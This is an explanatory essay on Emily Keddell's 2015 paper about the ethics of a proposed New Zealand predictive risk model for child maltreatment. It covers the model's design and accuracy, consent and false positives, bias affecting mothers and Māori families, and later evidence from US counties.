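# Emily Keddell's 2015 paper on the ethics of predicting child abuse in New Zealand

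## The New Zealand plan to score children for risk of abuse

"The ethics of predictive risk modelling in the Aotearoa/New Zealand child welfare context ..." is an article by Emily Keddell, published in the journal *Critical Social Policy* online in 2014 and in print in February 2015. It examines a 2012 New Zealand government plan to use a predictive risk model in child protection. Such a model uses a formula fitted to past records to score each child's chance of later being abused or neglected. Keddell argued that the plan raised serious ethical problems, such as the use of families' information without their consent, and that nobody had clear evidence that its benefits would outweigh them. She also thought the model could serve neoliberal politics, which treats social problems as individual failings and limits the state's responsibility for them. She suggested ways to use the model more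 ethically rather than rejecting it outright.

Keddell is a professor of social work at the University of Otago, where she has taught since 2005. She has also worked in child protection, residential work with children and family support, so she has first-hand experience of the kind of work the model was meant to assist.

### Who counted as vulnerable

On 27 July 2011 the New Zealand Government released *The Green Paper for Vulnerable Children*, a discussion document seeking public feedback on ideas before ministers made decisions. It drew about 10,000 submissions. The document used "vulnerable" broadly, estimating that 15 per cent of children under 18, or 163,000, would not do well in life without significant support. The bad outcomes it described included learning difficulties, poor health, addiction, crime and unemployment. It listed poverty, disability, violence at home and parents' mental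 illness among the things that made a child vulnerable.

The government set out its decisions in 2012 in *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children, Volume I*. The paper still defined vulnerability broadly, as a significant risk of harm to a child's wellbeing from unmet needs at home or in the wider community. But it focused only on children who had been maltreated and those at the greatest risk of maltreatment, and the government now hoped to identify and help some 20,000 to 30,000 children and families. In her opening statement, Paula Bennett, the Minister for Social Development, acknowledged the pressure of financial hardship but called it "never an excuse to neglect, beat, or abuse children".

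Keddell observes that the meaning of "vulnerable" narrowed between the two documents, from many poor outcomes, including poverty, to abuse and neglect. The texts mostly support this, but the longer *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children, Volume II*, which contains the evidence and reasoning, has a chapter on prevention that covers poverty, bad housing, alcohol and mental health. The Green Paper had also left economic policy to other parts of government, so poverty was never quite central. The documents differ more clearly in which children the new services were for.

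The same minister was overhauling the benefit system. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Welfare Reform* (2012) describes merging seven main benefits into three, pushing people harder towards work, and adding drug-testing rules and new "social obligations" for parents. The ministry and the Treasury estimated that the whole package might cut the number of people on benefits by 28,000 to 44,000 by 2016/17. In *More people into work and out of welfare dependency*, the ministry called the 2013 reforms the biggest overhaul of the country's social security since 1938.

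The social obligations required parents on a benefit to enrol their children with a doctor, complete a set of health checks and send them to early childhood education from the age of three. Keddell's paper puts the education requirement at 20 hours a week, but the government's *Social Security (Social Obligations—Attendance at Recognised Early Childhood Education Programme) Regulations 2013* set it at 15. The Otago Daily Times article *Obligations or engineering?* reported that parents who had not complied after three reminders would lose half their benefit, and that Bennett deemed the children of beneficiaries the "most vulnerable". The risk model scored only children in families that drew a benefit, so the same parents stood to face both reforms.

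### How the model worked

The Ministry of Social Development held records on benefits and on child protection. It commissioned a team at the University of Auckland, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, to find out whether the combined records could predict maltreatment. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012) gave the full account in *Vulnerable Children*, their September report to the ministry. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013) published *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, a shorter version, in a medical journal.

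The ministry linked the two sets of records by matching personal identifiers, then removed the identities before handing the data over. The children in the study were born between January 2003 and June 2006, so all of them had turned five by the end of the records. Each had been part of at least one benefit spell that began between the mother's pregnancy and the child's second birthday. A benefit spell is a period in which a child is included in a parent's or caregiver's welfare payment. A new spell began when the caregiver registered for a benefit or moved to a different type, or when the child's caregivers changed. The data covered 57,986 children and 103,397 spells.

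At the start of each spell before age two, the model would update the child's information and calculate a new score, so a child's score could rise or fall. The 2012 report gives the example of a child whose score might start low, then rise steeply when a new partner with a history of neglect joins the mother. But most children had only one spell, and for about 60 per cent the first spell started at or before birth, so the model would usually score a child only once, as a newborn.

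The model was meant to predict whether a child would have a substantiated finding of neglect or of physical, sexual or emotional abuse by age five. Substantiation is a social worker's recorded finding, after investigation, that a child was abused or neglected, and it requires clear and sufficient evidence. Vaithianathan and colleagues used the phrase "maltreatment finding" in their report to remind readers that substantiation is an administrative event. Some abuse never comes to the authorities' notice, so the model could not learn from it. The findings are not mainly about violence against the child. Among the children on benefits, 9.4 per cent had a finding of emotional abuse by age five and 1.7 per cent had one of physical or sexual abuse.

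From the linked records the team built 224 variables that might help with the prediction. It split the data at random, using 70 per cent to fit the formula and keeping back 30 per cent to test it. The fitting method was stepwise probit regression. Probit regression gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 by means of the bell-shaped normal curve:

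Probability of a finding = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … )

Here the x's are the facts about the family, the b's are the weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Stepwise" describes how the team chose the variables. The software started with all 224 and discarded those that exactly duplicated another variable or whose statistical link with the outcome was too weak, which left 132. A variable could stay with a p-value of up to 0.20. At that limit, a link at least as strong would turn up by chance one time in five even if the variable had no bearing on the outcome. In the article, Vaithianathan and colleagues defend this lenient threshold by arguing that many of the variables overlap, which makes each look less significant than it is. The 2012 report gives the threshold as 0.02, but this looks like a misprint, since the White Paper and the article both give 0.20.

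Nearly 45 per cent of the 224 candidate variables described the main caregiver, including age, number of older children, time on benefits, and whether child protection services had recorded abuse of the caregiver in childhood. Another 37 per cent described the caregiver's partner, including any criminal record, although a partner was present in only 29 per cent of spells. The remaining 18 per cent described the child.

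The team left ethnicity out because of concerns about racial stereotyping and about allocating services by race. It reported that including ethnicity made very little difference to performance, but did not show the data. The team also withheld the variables' weights from its 2012 report, partly because it feared people would interpret them crudely in light of existing prejudices. It warned that a variable's weight does not show that the variable causes abuse. The team had chosen the variables that best separated high-risk spells from low-risk ones, and a slightly different selection procedure might have kept different variables.

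### How accurate it was

The usual measure of a model like this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible cut-off score, the curve plots the proportion of true cases above the cut-off against the proportion of other cases above it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen spell that ended in a finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen spell that did not. Random scoring gives 50 per cent and perfect ranking gives 100. The Auckland model reached 76 per cent, which the 2012 report rates as "fair, approaching good" and compares to mammography for breast cancer in women without symptoms.

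The team also sorted the spells into ten equal groups, or risk deciles, with the highest scores in decile 10. This shows what an agency could expect if it acted on the scores, which a good ranking alone does not. Of the children whose first spell fell in decile 10, 47.8 per cent had a substantiated finding by age five. In decile 1 the figure was 1.7 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent among children who were never on a benefit. The article takes these percentages from the full sample, including the data used to fit the formula. This probably makes the model look only slightly better than it is, because the formula was fitted to more than 70,000 spells.

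Two further measures matter for the rest of the argument. Precision is the share of flagged children who later have a substantiated finding. The capture rate is the share of all children with a substantiated finding whom the model had flagged. They pull against each other, as the estimates in the 2012 report make plain:

| Deciles flagged | Children flagged each year | Precision | Capture rate among children on benefits | Capture rate among all New Zealand children |
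|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 1,425 | 48% | 25% | 21% |
| 9 and 10 | 3,284 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 5,398 | 30% | 59% | 49% |

For the top two deciles, precision and the national capture rate are both 37 per cent, but they measure different things. Precision is the share of flagged children who would go on to have a finding, which is 1,211 of 3,284. The other 2,073 would not. The capture rate means that flagging about 5 per cent of the country's children would pick out 37 per cent of all children with a finding by age five.

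A third percentage, 83, is the most likely to mislead. Of the 11,878 children in the birth cohort who had a finding of maltreatment by age five, 9,816 (83 per cent) had been on a benefit before they turned two. The 2012 report calls this a "very high 'capture' rate", but it involves no prediction. It is the share of maltreated children who appear in the benefit data, and therefore the largest share the model could identify. To flag all of them, an agency would have to flag every child on a benefit, about a third of all children in New Zealand. The top two deciles capture 44 per cent of the maltreated children on benefits, and 44 per cent of 83 per cent is the 37 per cent in the table.

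### What the scores were for

The Auckland team worked through one use of the scores, a voluntary home-visiting service for families in the top two deciles. It took as its example the Nurse Family Partnership, an American programme in which nurses visit low-income first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child is two. In one trial, 29 per cent of the families visited had a substantiated finding, against 54 per cent of the comparison group, a reduction of 46 per cent. Applying that reduction to New Zealand, and assuming that half the families accepted, the team estimated 280 fewer children with findings from each year's intake, at a cost of $48,000 for each finding avoided.

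The report gives a cost of $32,000 for decile 10 alone, which seems to rest on a mistake. A 46 per cent cut in the 341 findings expected there is 157, not the 184 in the report, which raises the cost to about $37,000. The difference matters little, because the authors describe the whole exercise as a "back of the envelope" calculation and say they are not advocating this particular programme.

They were firmer about ethics. They wrote in the report that a full ethical evaluation is necessary before anyone implements the model, and that agencies should generally not impose services on a family because of a score. They also raised some hard questions. If a new partner's history raises a child's score, must the ministry tell the mother? If a high-risk family turns down help and the child later suffers abuse, is the ministry to blame? Tim Dare, the philosopher on the team, later wrote an ethical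 review.

The government's proposal differed somewhat from the home-visiting scheme. Under Volume II of the White Paper, the contact details of any child above a certain risk threshold would go to a local Children's Team, a new group of professionals from health, education and social services. The team would carry out a full assessment and decide whether the family needed anything further. The government expected that some of these children would not be at risk, so a skilled professional would assess each one. The model's introduction depended on a feasibility study and a trial in pilot sites. The feasibility study would also consider whether and when to ask parents for consent before scoring their children.

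## Consent, false positives and stigma

Keddell applies two familiar ethical tests to the plan: whether it respects the duties a government owes to people, such as keeping their information private, and whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. Tim Dare had already considered many of the same objections in his review for the ministry, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, which he finished in September 2013. He concluded that using the model was ethically justified if the ministry addressed his 17 recommendations. Keddell's bibliography lists a talk Dare gave that year but not the review, and neither author directly answers the other's argument.

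### Consent

Parents give the ministry information to get a benefit. The model would reuse that information to produce a risk score for an identifiable child, which Keddell objects to as a breach of privacy. The Auckland team used records without names, but a model in practical use would need names so that someone could contact the family.

Asking parents for consent might not solve the problem, because Keddell argues that someone applying for essential income is not free to refuse. Dare considers the same worry by looking at the benefit forms, where the ministry told applicants that it collected their information for the "care and protection needs of children" and to support the family. One could therefore argue that anyone who signed had agreed. Dare grants that applicants cannot negotiate the terms, but says that people often choose reluctantly from few options and that their choices can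 still be autonomous. He thinks it would be paternalistic to disregard what applicants had agreed to.

This reply is insufficient. A parent who would lose her income by refusing is hardly deciding whether the ministry may score her child, even though a choice between unattractive options can be a real one.

Dare did not base his argument on the forms. When a referee asked whether applicants understood that the ministry could use their information to classify them as high risk for child maltreatment, he agreed that they probably did not. He also pointed out that a wider model would draw on birth registrations, which the law requires and which therefore do not show consent. He and Keddell nearly agree on the narrow question of whether benefit applicants had consented.

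Dare argues that a parent's right to privacy can conflict with a child's right to protection, so someone has to weigh one against the other. He notes that the Privacy Act already let the Privacy Commissioner authorise an otherwise forbidden use of information when the public interest clearly outweighed the intrusion. He would also limit what social workers see, perhaps to a list of names with no scores or family details, unless agencies could show that they needed more. That would meet some of Keddell's objection, but the ministry would still calculate a score for each child without the parents' consent.

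The legal obstacles were smaller. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), the ministry study that the White Paper had called for, concluded that linking benefit and child protection records would comply with the Privacy Act because the ministry would be using the data for a directly related purpose. Linking records from different departments might need new authority.

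### Acting before any harm

Keddell also argues that the state normally overrides parents' rights only after harm has occurred, whereas risk scores encourage it to act earlier. Dare answers by citing John Stuart Mill, who held that a government may restrict people's liberty to prevent harm to others before it occurs. Mill also warned that governments can easily abuse preventive powers, since almost any freedom could be said to make some offence easier. Dare concludes that agencies should use the least intrusive means that will work.

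Dare recommended that families should be free to refuse help. He rejected the argument that a high score could justify compulsion because nearly half the children in the top decile later had a finding, which is close to the "balance of probabilities" that civil courts require. Courts apply that standard to a wrong that has already happened, after the accused has had a chance to answer, whereas a high score is a forecast about a family that may have done nothing. He also had practical reasons, since people tend to resist services forced on them and may avoid the agencies altogether.

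Keddell's objection is much weaker if help is voluntary and families can refuse it without penalty. In 2013, Vaithianathan and colleagues asked whether an agency should increase its surveillance of a high-risk family that declined help, but they left the question open. Increased surveillance would penalise the family for refusing, so the help would not really be voluntary.

### How many families the model would wrongly flag

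Keddell assesses the plan's consequences using a test from Eileen Munro, a British scholar of child protection. The test covers how accurate the prediction is, whether the problem is treatable, and what damage the screening might do.

The 2013 article by Vaithianathan and colleagues reports mostly percentages, from which approximate numbers of children can be calculated. Of the 57,986 children, 13.3 per cent, or about 7,710, had a substantiated finding after a benefit spell began and before they turned five. The top two deciles contained 15.9 per cent of the children, about 9,220, and 44 per cent of those with findings, about 3,390. The other 5,830 or so were false positives, meaning children who were flagged but had no substantiated finding before they turned five. Flagging only the top decile would have picked out about 4,000 children, roughly half of them false positives.

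For the top two deciles, these counts match the 37 per cent precision in the 2012 report. The published national capture rate also happens to be 37 per cent, but it may be slightly too high, since 3,390 is only 29 per cent of the 11,878 maltreated children in the whole birth cohort. The gap may come from children whose only maltreatment findings came before the benefit spell, since the model could not have predicted those findings.

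Dare gives a "false positive rate of 63%" for the top two deciles, meaning that 63 per cent of the families the model flagged were flagged wrongly. Statisticians more often use the term for the share of all children without a finding whom a model flags, which here is 5,830 out of about 50,270, or 12 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to a social worker about to visit a flagged family, and the second to a parent on a benefit who wants to know how likely a mistaken flag is.

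How much a false positive matters depends on what it leads to. Dare compares the model with a blood test for prostate cancer, in which only about a quarter of men who test positive have the disease. A false positive on that test can lead to a biopsy, and about a third of men who have a biopsy suffer at least moderately unpleasant symptoms. An offer of home visits is much milder, and may help a family that would never have harmed its child. Some of the model's false positives were also only provisional, since slightly more than half of the children in the top decile had a finding by age seven.

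Other reviewers have been less willing to accept such errors. According to the feasibility study, a Canadian task force on preventive health care recommended against screening for child maltreatment because of the high rate of false positives and the harm of labelling parents as potential abusers. Its American counterpart found too little evidence to recommend for or against it.

The ministry's researchers built a new model that covered about 94 per cent of newborns, instead of only those on benefits. It added birth registrations and criminal sentences to the benefit and child protection records, and predicted whether a child would have a finding by age two. The researchers used it to rank 62,273 children born in 2007 and followed their records to age five. The area under the ROC curve was 87 to 89 per cent in their tests, well above the Auckland model's 76. Yet of the 3,114 children in the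 top 5 per cent of scores, 2,163 (69 per cent) had no finding by age five. A model can rank children better and still have lower precision because findings are rarer in the whole population (4.8 per cent) than among children on benefits.

The researchers also found errors in the linked records. New Zealand has no single identity number across government systems, so they had to match people by details such as names and dates of birth. In a sample they checked by hand, strict matching rules linked the child and all the associated adults correctly in 82 per cent of cases, and the errors were all missed links. Looser rules raised this to 94 per cent, but attached a stranger's record to 4 of the 176 adults. A parent could therefore get a high score because of someone else's history. The researchers recommended that staff review the links before anyone approached a family.

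New Zealand never put its model into use, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a similar one. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, describe Hello Baby, a programme that began as a pilot in September 2020. The county runs the model six weeks after a birth to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home by age three because of maltreatment. Families in the top 5 per cent get priority for the most intensive services. Mothers receive information about the programme at the hospital, with a postcard they can return to opt out. This avoids one of Keddell's objections, since the choice does not arise as part of an application for income, but the county still treats mothers who don't reply as having agreed.

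The paper's abstract gives a precision of 54.10 per cent and a recall (capture rate) of 19.93 per cent, but these appear to be the wrong way round. In the results section, 19.9 per cent of the flagged children later had a removal, and they made up 54.0 per cent of all children who did. Only about 1.8 per cent of the children in the study had a removal, so even a perfect model that flagged 5 per cent of births could reach a precision of only about 36 per cent.

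| Model and cut-off | Children scored | Outcome | Precision | Capture rate among children scored | Share of children without the outcome whom the model flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland, top two deciles | Those on a benefit before age two | Finding by age five | 37% | 44% | 12% |
| Ministry, top 5% | Nearly all newborns | Finding by age five | 31% | 32% | 3.6% |
| Hello Baby, top 5% | Newborns in one US county | Removal by age three | 20% | 54% | 4.1% |

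The last-column figures for the Auckland model and Hello Baby are calculations. The outcomes and populations differ between models, so the rows can't be used to rank them, but at these cut-offs every model flags more families wrongly than correctly. The Hello Baby scores seem to track serious harm. Flagged children were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, accident or maltreatment.

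### Whether the help would work

Keddell doubts that standard programmes would help the families a model picks out, and worries that the approach itself would damage their trust in services. Dare repeats the Auckland team's more hopeful estimate of 280 cases prevented, though he gives it "for every two years" of the programme. The team's arithmetic gives that number for a single year's intake, so Dare may have been thinking of the roughly two years each family would spend in the programme.

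Both percentages behind the estimate are uncertain. The 50 per cent uptake is an assumption, and the number of cases prevented is proportional to it, so an uptake of 25 per cent would prevent about 140 cases. Vaithianathan and colleagues note in their Hello Baby paper that few families, especially those at high risk, enrol in and complete such programmes. The 46 per cent reduction in findings comes from a trial with a fifteen-year follow-up, whereas the estimate concerns findings by age five.

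The Nurse Family Partnership, the programme in the trial, was also for first-time mothers. In the ministry's feasibility study, more than half of the 3,000 newborns with the highest scores came from families that already had children. So even if the programme worked as well in New Zealand as in the trial, many of the flagged families would not be the kind it was designed for.

Dare acknowledged that researchers had tested the Nurse Family Partnership's effect on substantiated maltreatment at only one of its three trial sites. In trials of Early Start, a New Zealand home-visiting programme, parents reported less harsh punishment, but the child protection agency's records showed no difference in contacts. Reviews of the field found that home visits improved parenting more clearly than they reduced maltreatment. The later Hello Baby paper cites a review of randomised trials in which only two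 programmes significantly reduced maltreatment. One was the Nurse Family Partnership, but more recent versions of it have not reproduced the long-term effects.

Dare answers that treatability should not be a yes-or-no condition. He argues that screening is acceptable if the families screened gain more than they lose, and that better parenting counts as a gain even if nobody can show a fall in abuse. This is reasonable, but if the main benefit is better parenting, it is less clear why the state should choose families by predicting abuse, which invites suspicion of them.

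He largely shares Keddell's worry about trust. Many flagged families would have no current relationship with a professional, and asking the nurses who already visit families with young children to take on the new role might damage their relationships with those families. The ministry's researchers were also concerned that scoring children before birth might discourage high-risk mothers from using maternity services.

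### Mothers, Māori and stigma

Keddell expects the model to over-identify mothers and Māori, even though it contains no ethnicity variable. It would over-identify mothers because benefit files describe the parent who has care of the child, usually the mother, and often hold nothing about the other parent. A mother's history can therefore raise the score while an absent father's is missing from the data. The feasibility study gives no separate results for mothers, but it reports that children of single parents were 25 per cent of all newborns, 74 per cent of those with a finding by age two and 88 per cent of the 3,000 with the highest scores.

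Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, explain that leaving ethnicity out of a model does little good if the remaining variables are correlated with it. Where neighbourhoods differ in their ethnic make-up, for example, an address reveals much of the same information. The strongest predictors in the ministry's model included long periods on a benefit and earlier contact with child protection services. Both are more common among Māori families, so a model can pick out Māori children even without data on ethnicity.

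The ministry's figures support Keddell's claim about the direction of the disparity. Among newborns of known ethnicity, Māori were 28 per cent of all children, 61 per cent of those with a finding by age two and 69 per cent of the 3,000 with the highest scores. Most of the disparity was already in the findings, though, and the model added a smaller amount.

The false positives also fell unevenly. With the top 5 per cent flagged, the model wrongly picked out 8.2 per cent of Māori children who had no finding by age five, against 3.6 per cent of all children without one. Subtracting the Māori figures from the totals gives about 2 per cent for everyone else, so a Māori child with no finding was about four times as likely to be flagged. Yet flags on Māori children were correct more often, 33 per cent of the time against about 26 per cent for other children. Both are possible because recorded findings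 were much more common among Māori children. The researchers left open whether those findings reflect the true amount of abuse.

The researchers tested a remedy that used separate models for Māori and other children and flagged each group in proportion to its share of known maltreatment. This lowered precision only from 30.7 to 30.1 per cent, but it requires using ethnicity, which both research teams had left out as a predictor. It would also be awkward in practice, because birth registration is the best source for a child's ethnicity, and more than a third of the 3,000 highest-scoring children had no registered birth at three months. The researchers could not find a way to correct every imbalance at once. For instance, adjusting for families whose older children had a child protection history increased the over-representation of younger parents.

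People on benefits already faced a great deal of discrimination, and Dare thought the stigma of a high-risk label might make abuse more likely by adding to a family's stress and isolation. He recommended that only senior, trained staff see the results, and that agencies treat flagged families as much like other families as possible. He left the specific concerns of Māori to a separate review, saying he lacked the expertise and standing to address them.

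His main reply is that, even without a risk score, social workers draw conclusions from poverty, intrude on families that pose no danger and notice what confirms their suspicions. A score might make this worse if a worker who knows that a family is in the top decile goes looking for problems, but it might also give the worker something to check a prejudice against.

Current figures support him to the extent that large disparities exist without a model. Aroturuki Tamariki, New Zealand's Independent Children's Monitor, said in its release *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026), citing its 2024/25 report, that Māori accounted for 27 per cent of the youth population, 57 per cent of reports of concern and 68 per cent of children in care. These figures also support Keddell's worry, because a model fitted to such records would start from those disparities.

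Another weakness of the comparison is that both Dare and the government wanted existing referral routes to continue alongside the model. Families would then face the mistakes of both professionals and the model, unless the scores also led professionals to make fewer mistakes.

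## Individual blame, the measurement of abuse and the neoliberal charge

In the second half of her paper, Keddell turns from the model's effects on families to the assumptions behind it. She borrows an axiom from Houston, Spratt and Devaney's 2010 framework for judging the ethics of preventive child welfare. The axiom is that an ethical inquiry should examine the ideas a policy rests on, as well as its duties and results. Keddell therefore asks what the plan implies about the causes of abuse, how statistical prediction affects public debate, and which ideas of risk the plan promotes.

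Keddell thinks the plan traces abuse to individual parents and makes political choices look like technical ones. She also expects it to encourage people to see risk as a plain fact about a family.

### Whether the model blames parents

Keddell's argument that the model could become a neoliberal tool runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's variables mostly describe parents, so families appear to be the source of the risk.
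2. Poverty and inequality drop out of view as causes of abuse.
3. Responsibility for preventing abuse moves from the government to parents and front-line workers.
4. The government was also threatening parents with benefit cuts and widening its surveillance of families, which made this reading of the scores likely.
5. The model is therefore likely to serve neoliberal politics.

The description of the variables is fair, since most of them concerned a caregiver or a caregiver's partner. Wider causes are also missing for a mathematical reason. The model ranks children by the differences between them, so it can't use anything that is the same for all of them. If benefits were too low for any family to live on, every child might be at greater risk, but this would change only the formula's constant, b₀, and leave the ranking the same.

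Poverty enters the model indirectly, through the time a caregiver has spent on a benefit. This makes poverty look like part of one parent's history rather than a condition that a government could change.

The Auckland team had warned that a predictor need not be a cause. The ministry's study, *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children*, adds that the records leave out factors such as poor bonding between mother and child or the presence of a supportive adult. The data therefore can't explain why abuse happens or what protects children from it. Time on a benefit might predict a finding of abuse because poverty puts parents under stress, because an illness keeps a parent out of work and makes caring for a child harder, or because officials see more of families on benefits.

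Keddell worries about how ministers, journalists and social workers would interpret the model's scores, which are not judgements that parents are to blame. A warning in a technical report may never reach these people.

The claim that responsibility would move away from the government is weaker. The home-visiting scheme in the Auckland team's example would have cost about $13.5 million for each year's intake, so the government would have been doing more for these families. The claim would be stronger if the money were taken from services for everyone, or if officials blamed families when a programme failed. Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, quotes two reviewers of the model, Fluke and Wulczyn, who feared such blame and asked whether a family that "failed" in an ineffective programme might then be more likely to lose its child.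 Keddell also warns that social workers may fear personal blame if they do not act on a high score.

The benefit reforms are Keddell's best evidence, since the parents the government planned to score also faced losing part of their income. Evidence from elsewhere does not show that risk models always make agencies harsher. Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight American states and found that adopting a model during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 per cent, with the fall concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Those families were already under investigation, whereas the New Zealand plan would have drawn attention to families nobody had reported.

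Keddell concludes that the model is a tool with no inherent politics, a milder position than her title might suggest. Her argument makes it plausible that the New Zealand government of the time would have used the scores in a neoliberal way, but another government could use the same scores to justify spending more on poor families.

### What a substantiated finding measures

The Auckland team compared the model's accuracy with that of mammography, and Keddell partly accepts the comparison. Screening can find people who need help without explaining their condition or blaming them for it. But no test can confirm that a parent has abused a child the way a biopsy can confirm cancer. The model predicts substantiations, which depend partly on a social worker's judgement and on where the family lives.

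Keddell's 2015 paper reports that social workers substantiated 5.9 per cent of notifications (reports of concern about a child) in Wellington, but 48.2 per cent in Whakatane. Emotional abuse and neglect, which are harder to define than physical injury, made up 80 per cent of cases.

Her 2016 article in *Policy Quarterly* develops the point with newer data. In 2014, New Zealand had 146,657 notifications and 19,623 substantiated findings, about 70 per cent of which were for emotional abuse or neglect. Among notifications that the agency thought needed further action, the substantiation rate was 26 per cent in Canterbury and 50 per cent in Midlands. Both rates had hardly changed since 2010, which suggests lasting differences in local practice. Rates at individual offices ranged from 16.2 per cent in Timaru to 54.1 per cent in Taumarunui. Wellington's earlier rate of 5.9 per cent is far below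 this range, possibly because notifications were counted differently.

These differences matter less to the model than they first appear to. The model predicts the chance of a finding for each child, not for each notification, and the two can vary in different ways, as three of the offices in her article show:

| Office, 2014 | Children notified | Notifications substantiated | Children with a finding |
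|---|---|---|---|
| Clendon | 9.4% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Ōtara | 4.7% | 45.3% | 2.1% |
| Wairoa | 11.3% | 18% | 2% |

Ōtara's substantiation rate, the share of reports its office confirmed, was two and a half times Wairoa's. But people in Wairoa reported many more children, so almost the same share of children had a finding in both places. The two offices would therefore look much the same in a model's data, though Clendon would still have more findings.

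There is more direct evidence that place affects the predictions. In the ministry's model for newborns, the local child protection office was the fourth most predictive variable. Keddell ranks it fourth of the 13 variables the model kept, but fourth of 15 in a later blog post, *Risk prediction tools in child welfare contexts*. The office dropped to fifth when the ministry looked across 16 versions of the model.

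Keddell reasons that if offices differed only because some areas had more abuse, knowing the office would no longer improve the model's predictions once the model took account of other signs of need. Since it still did, she concludes that something about the offices themselves affects the findings. This is likely but not certain, because the ministry's data left out many causes of abuse, and the office could also reflect real local differences that nobody had recorded.

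An Israeli experiment she cites makes her explanation more believable. Social workers read invented cases that differed in the family's level of risk, class and ethnic group. In the high-risk cases, they recommended removing 87 per cent of the children from poorer families and 26 per cent of those from better-off families. Removal is a different decision from substantiation, but the experiment shows how much a family's class can affect professional judgement.

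Practice can also change over time. In New Zealand, substantiated cases of emotional abuse fell from 7,992 in the nine months to March 2014 to 6,326 in the same months a year later, and cases of neglect fell from 3,510 to 2,695. Notifications and findings of other types of abuse were stable. Keddell suspects that social workers had begun to apply different criteria. If so, a model fitted to the older findings would predict decisions that the agency no longer made in the same way.

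Keddell also describes how one finding of abuse can make another more likely. The agency already watched for babies born to mothers whose older children had been taken into care, so it was more likely to notice abuse in those families. A known history could also make a social worker more willing to substantiate a new concern. A model fitted to these records would give past findings too much weight and direct more attention to the same families, while abuse in families unknown to the agency would remain hard to detect.

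Keddell's objection to predicting all types of abuse with one model is less convincing. She argues that different types have different causes, so a combined model may lose the real risk factors and keep irrelevant ones. Vaithianathan and colleagues had tested separate models for each type and found little advantage in them. Among children on benefits, the top two deciles of the general model contained 54 per cent of those with a finding of neglect, 43 per cent of those with a finding of emotional abuse and 39 per cent of those with a finding of physical or sexual abuse. The general score was therefore useful for every type, though least useful for physical and sexual abuse. The ministry judged that a model for only physical abuse or related injuries was not feasible, because such cases were rare and the predictions were poorer.

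Keddell does not always keep to her own distinction between abuse and a finding of abuse. She writes in the 2015 paper that 37 per cent of the flagged families "will go on to abuse their children". That figure is the model's precision, the share of flagged families with a later finding of abuse. By her own argument, nobody knows what percentage will abuse their children.

One way round the problem is to check the scores against events that social workers do not decide. In 2018, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, did this for New Zealand. They built a model using children born in 2010 and applied it to those born in 2011. They then compared the children with the highest scores with all the others:

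| Children flagged | Deaths after the first four weeks of life | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of scores | 4.8 times the rate of other children | 2 times |
| Top 20% of scores | 4.2 times | 1.8 times |

This is a strong reply to the idea that the model merely predicts the habits of social workers. But it does not show that the model is good at detecting abuse in particular, since poverty and poor housing also make children more likely to fall ill, get hurt or die. Keddell argues that most families referred to child protection have high needs but do not pose an immediate danger to their children. The results fit that description too. They are a good reason to offer these families help, but not to treat the parents as likely abusers.

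### Whether people treat scores as facts

Keddell warns of reification, which means treating a judgement or a statistical construct as a fact. A model turns many uncertain decisions about abuse into a single number, which can look more certain than those decisions were. In her 2016 article, she writes that practitioners tend to treat statistics as a "received truth". They might intrude too much on a family with a high score and overlook a dangerous family with a low one.

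Recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly contradict this. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of alleged maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, which predicted the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams discussed each report first, then looked at the score and decided whether to investigate.

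The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and found mid-range scores useless. When a score differed from their judgment, they usually explained it away, saying for instance that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or lacked information about the current report. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant link between scores and decisions overall.

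Some of what they saw does fit Keddell's fear. The screen showed how often children with each score went into care, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. Even at the maximum of 20, the chance of removal was 35 per cent. Yet in one of the two exceptions, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing a report of alleged sexual abuse, and the team passed the concerns to colleagues who were already looking into the family. The caseworkers also never questioned a score that supported their decision, so a score could make them more confident in a mistaken decision.

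The study covers one county soon after it introduced the model, and the caseworkers formed an opinion before they saw the score. Scores can have more influence in other settings. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later referrals. The researchers found no evidence that access widened racial disparities.

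The supervisors clearly paid attention to the scores, but that does not mean they treated them as certain. Keddell is right that a score can change what happens to a family, but her broader claim that practitioners tend to accept scores as truth is too strong. Neither study tests what would happen if a team received a newborn's name because of a high score, with no report of harm. The score would then be the team's main reason for concern and might influence its decisions more.

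Human judgement is not a safe standard of comparison either, as Keddell acknowledges. Her blog post cites a New Zealand study of decisions about new notifications, in which social workers were accurate 60 per cent of the time and a model 66 per cent. She then argues that the social workers were far more accurate than the ministry's earlier model for newborns, which was right about only 25 per cent of the children in its top decile. But the 25 per cent covers only flagged children, while the 60 per cent seems to cover all decisions. The newborn model's task was also harder, because it involved forecasts about families nobody had reported.

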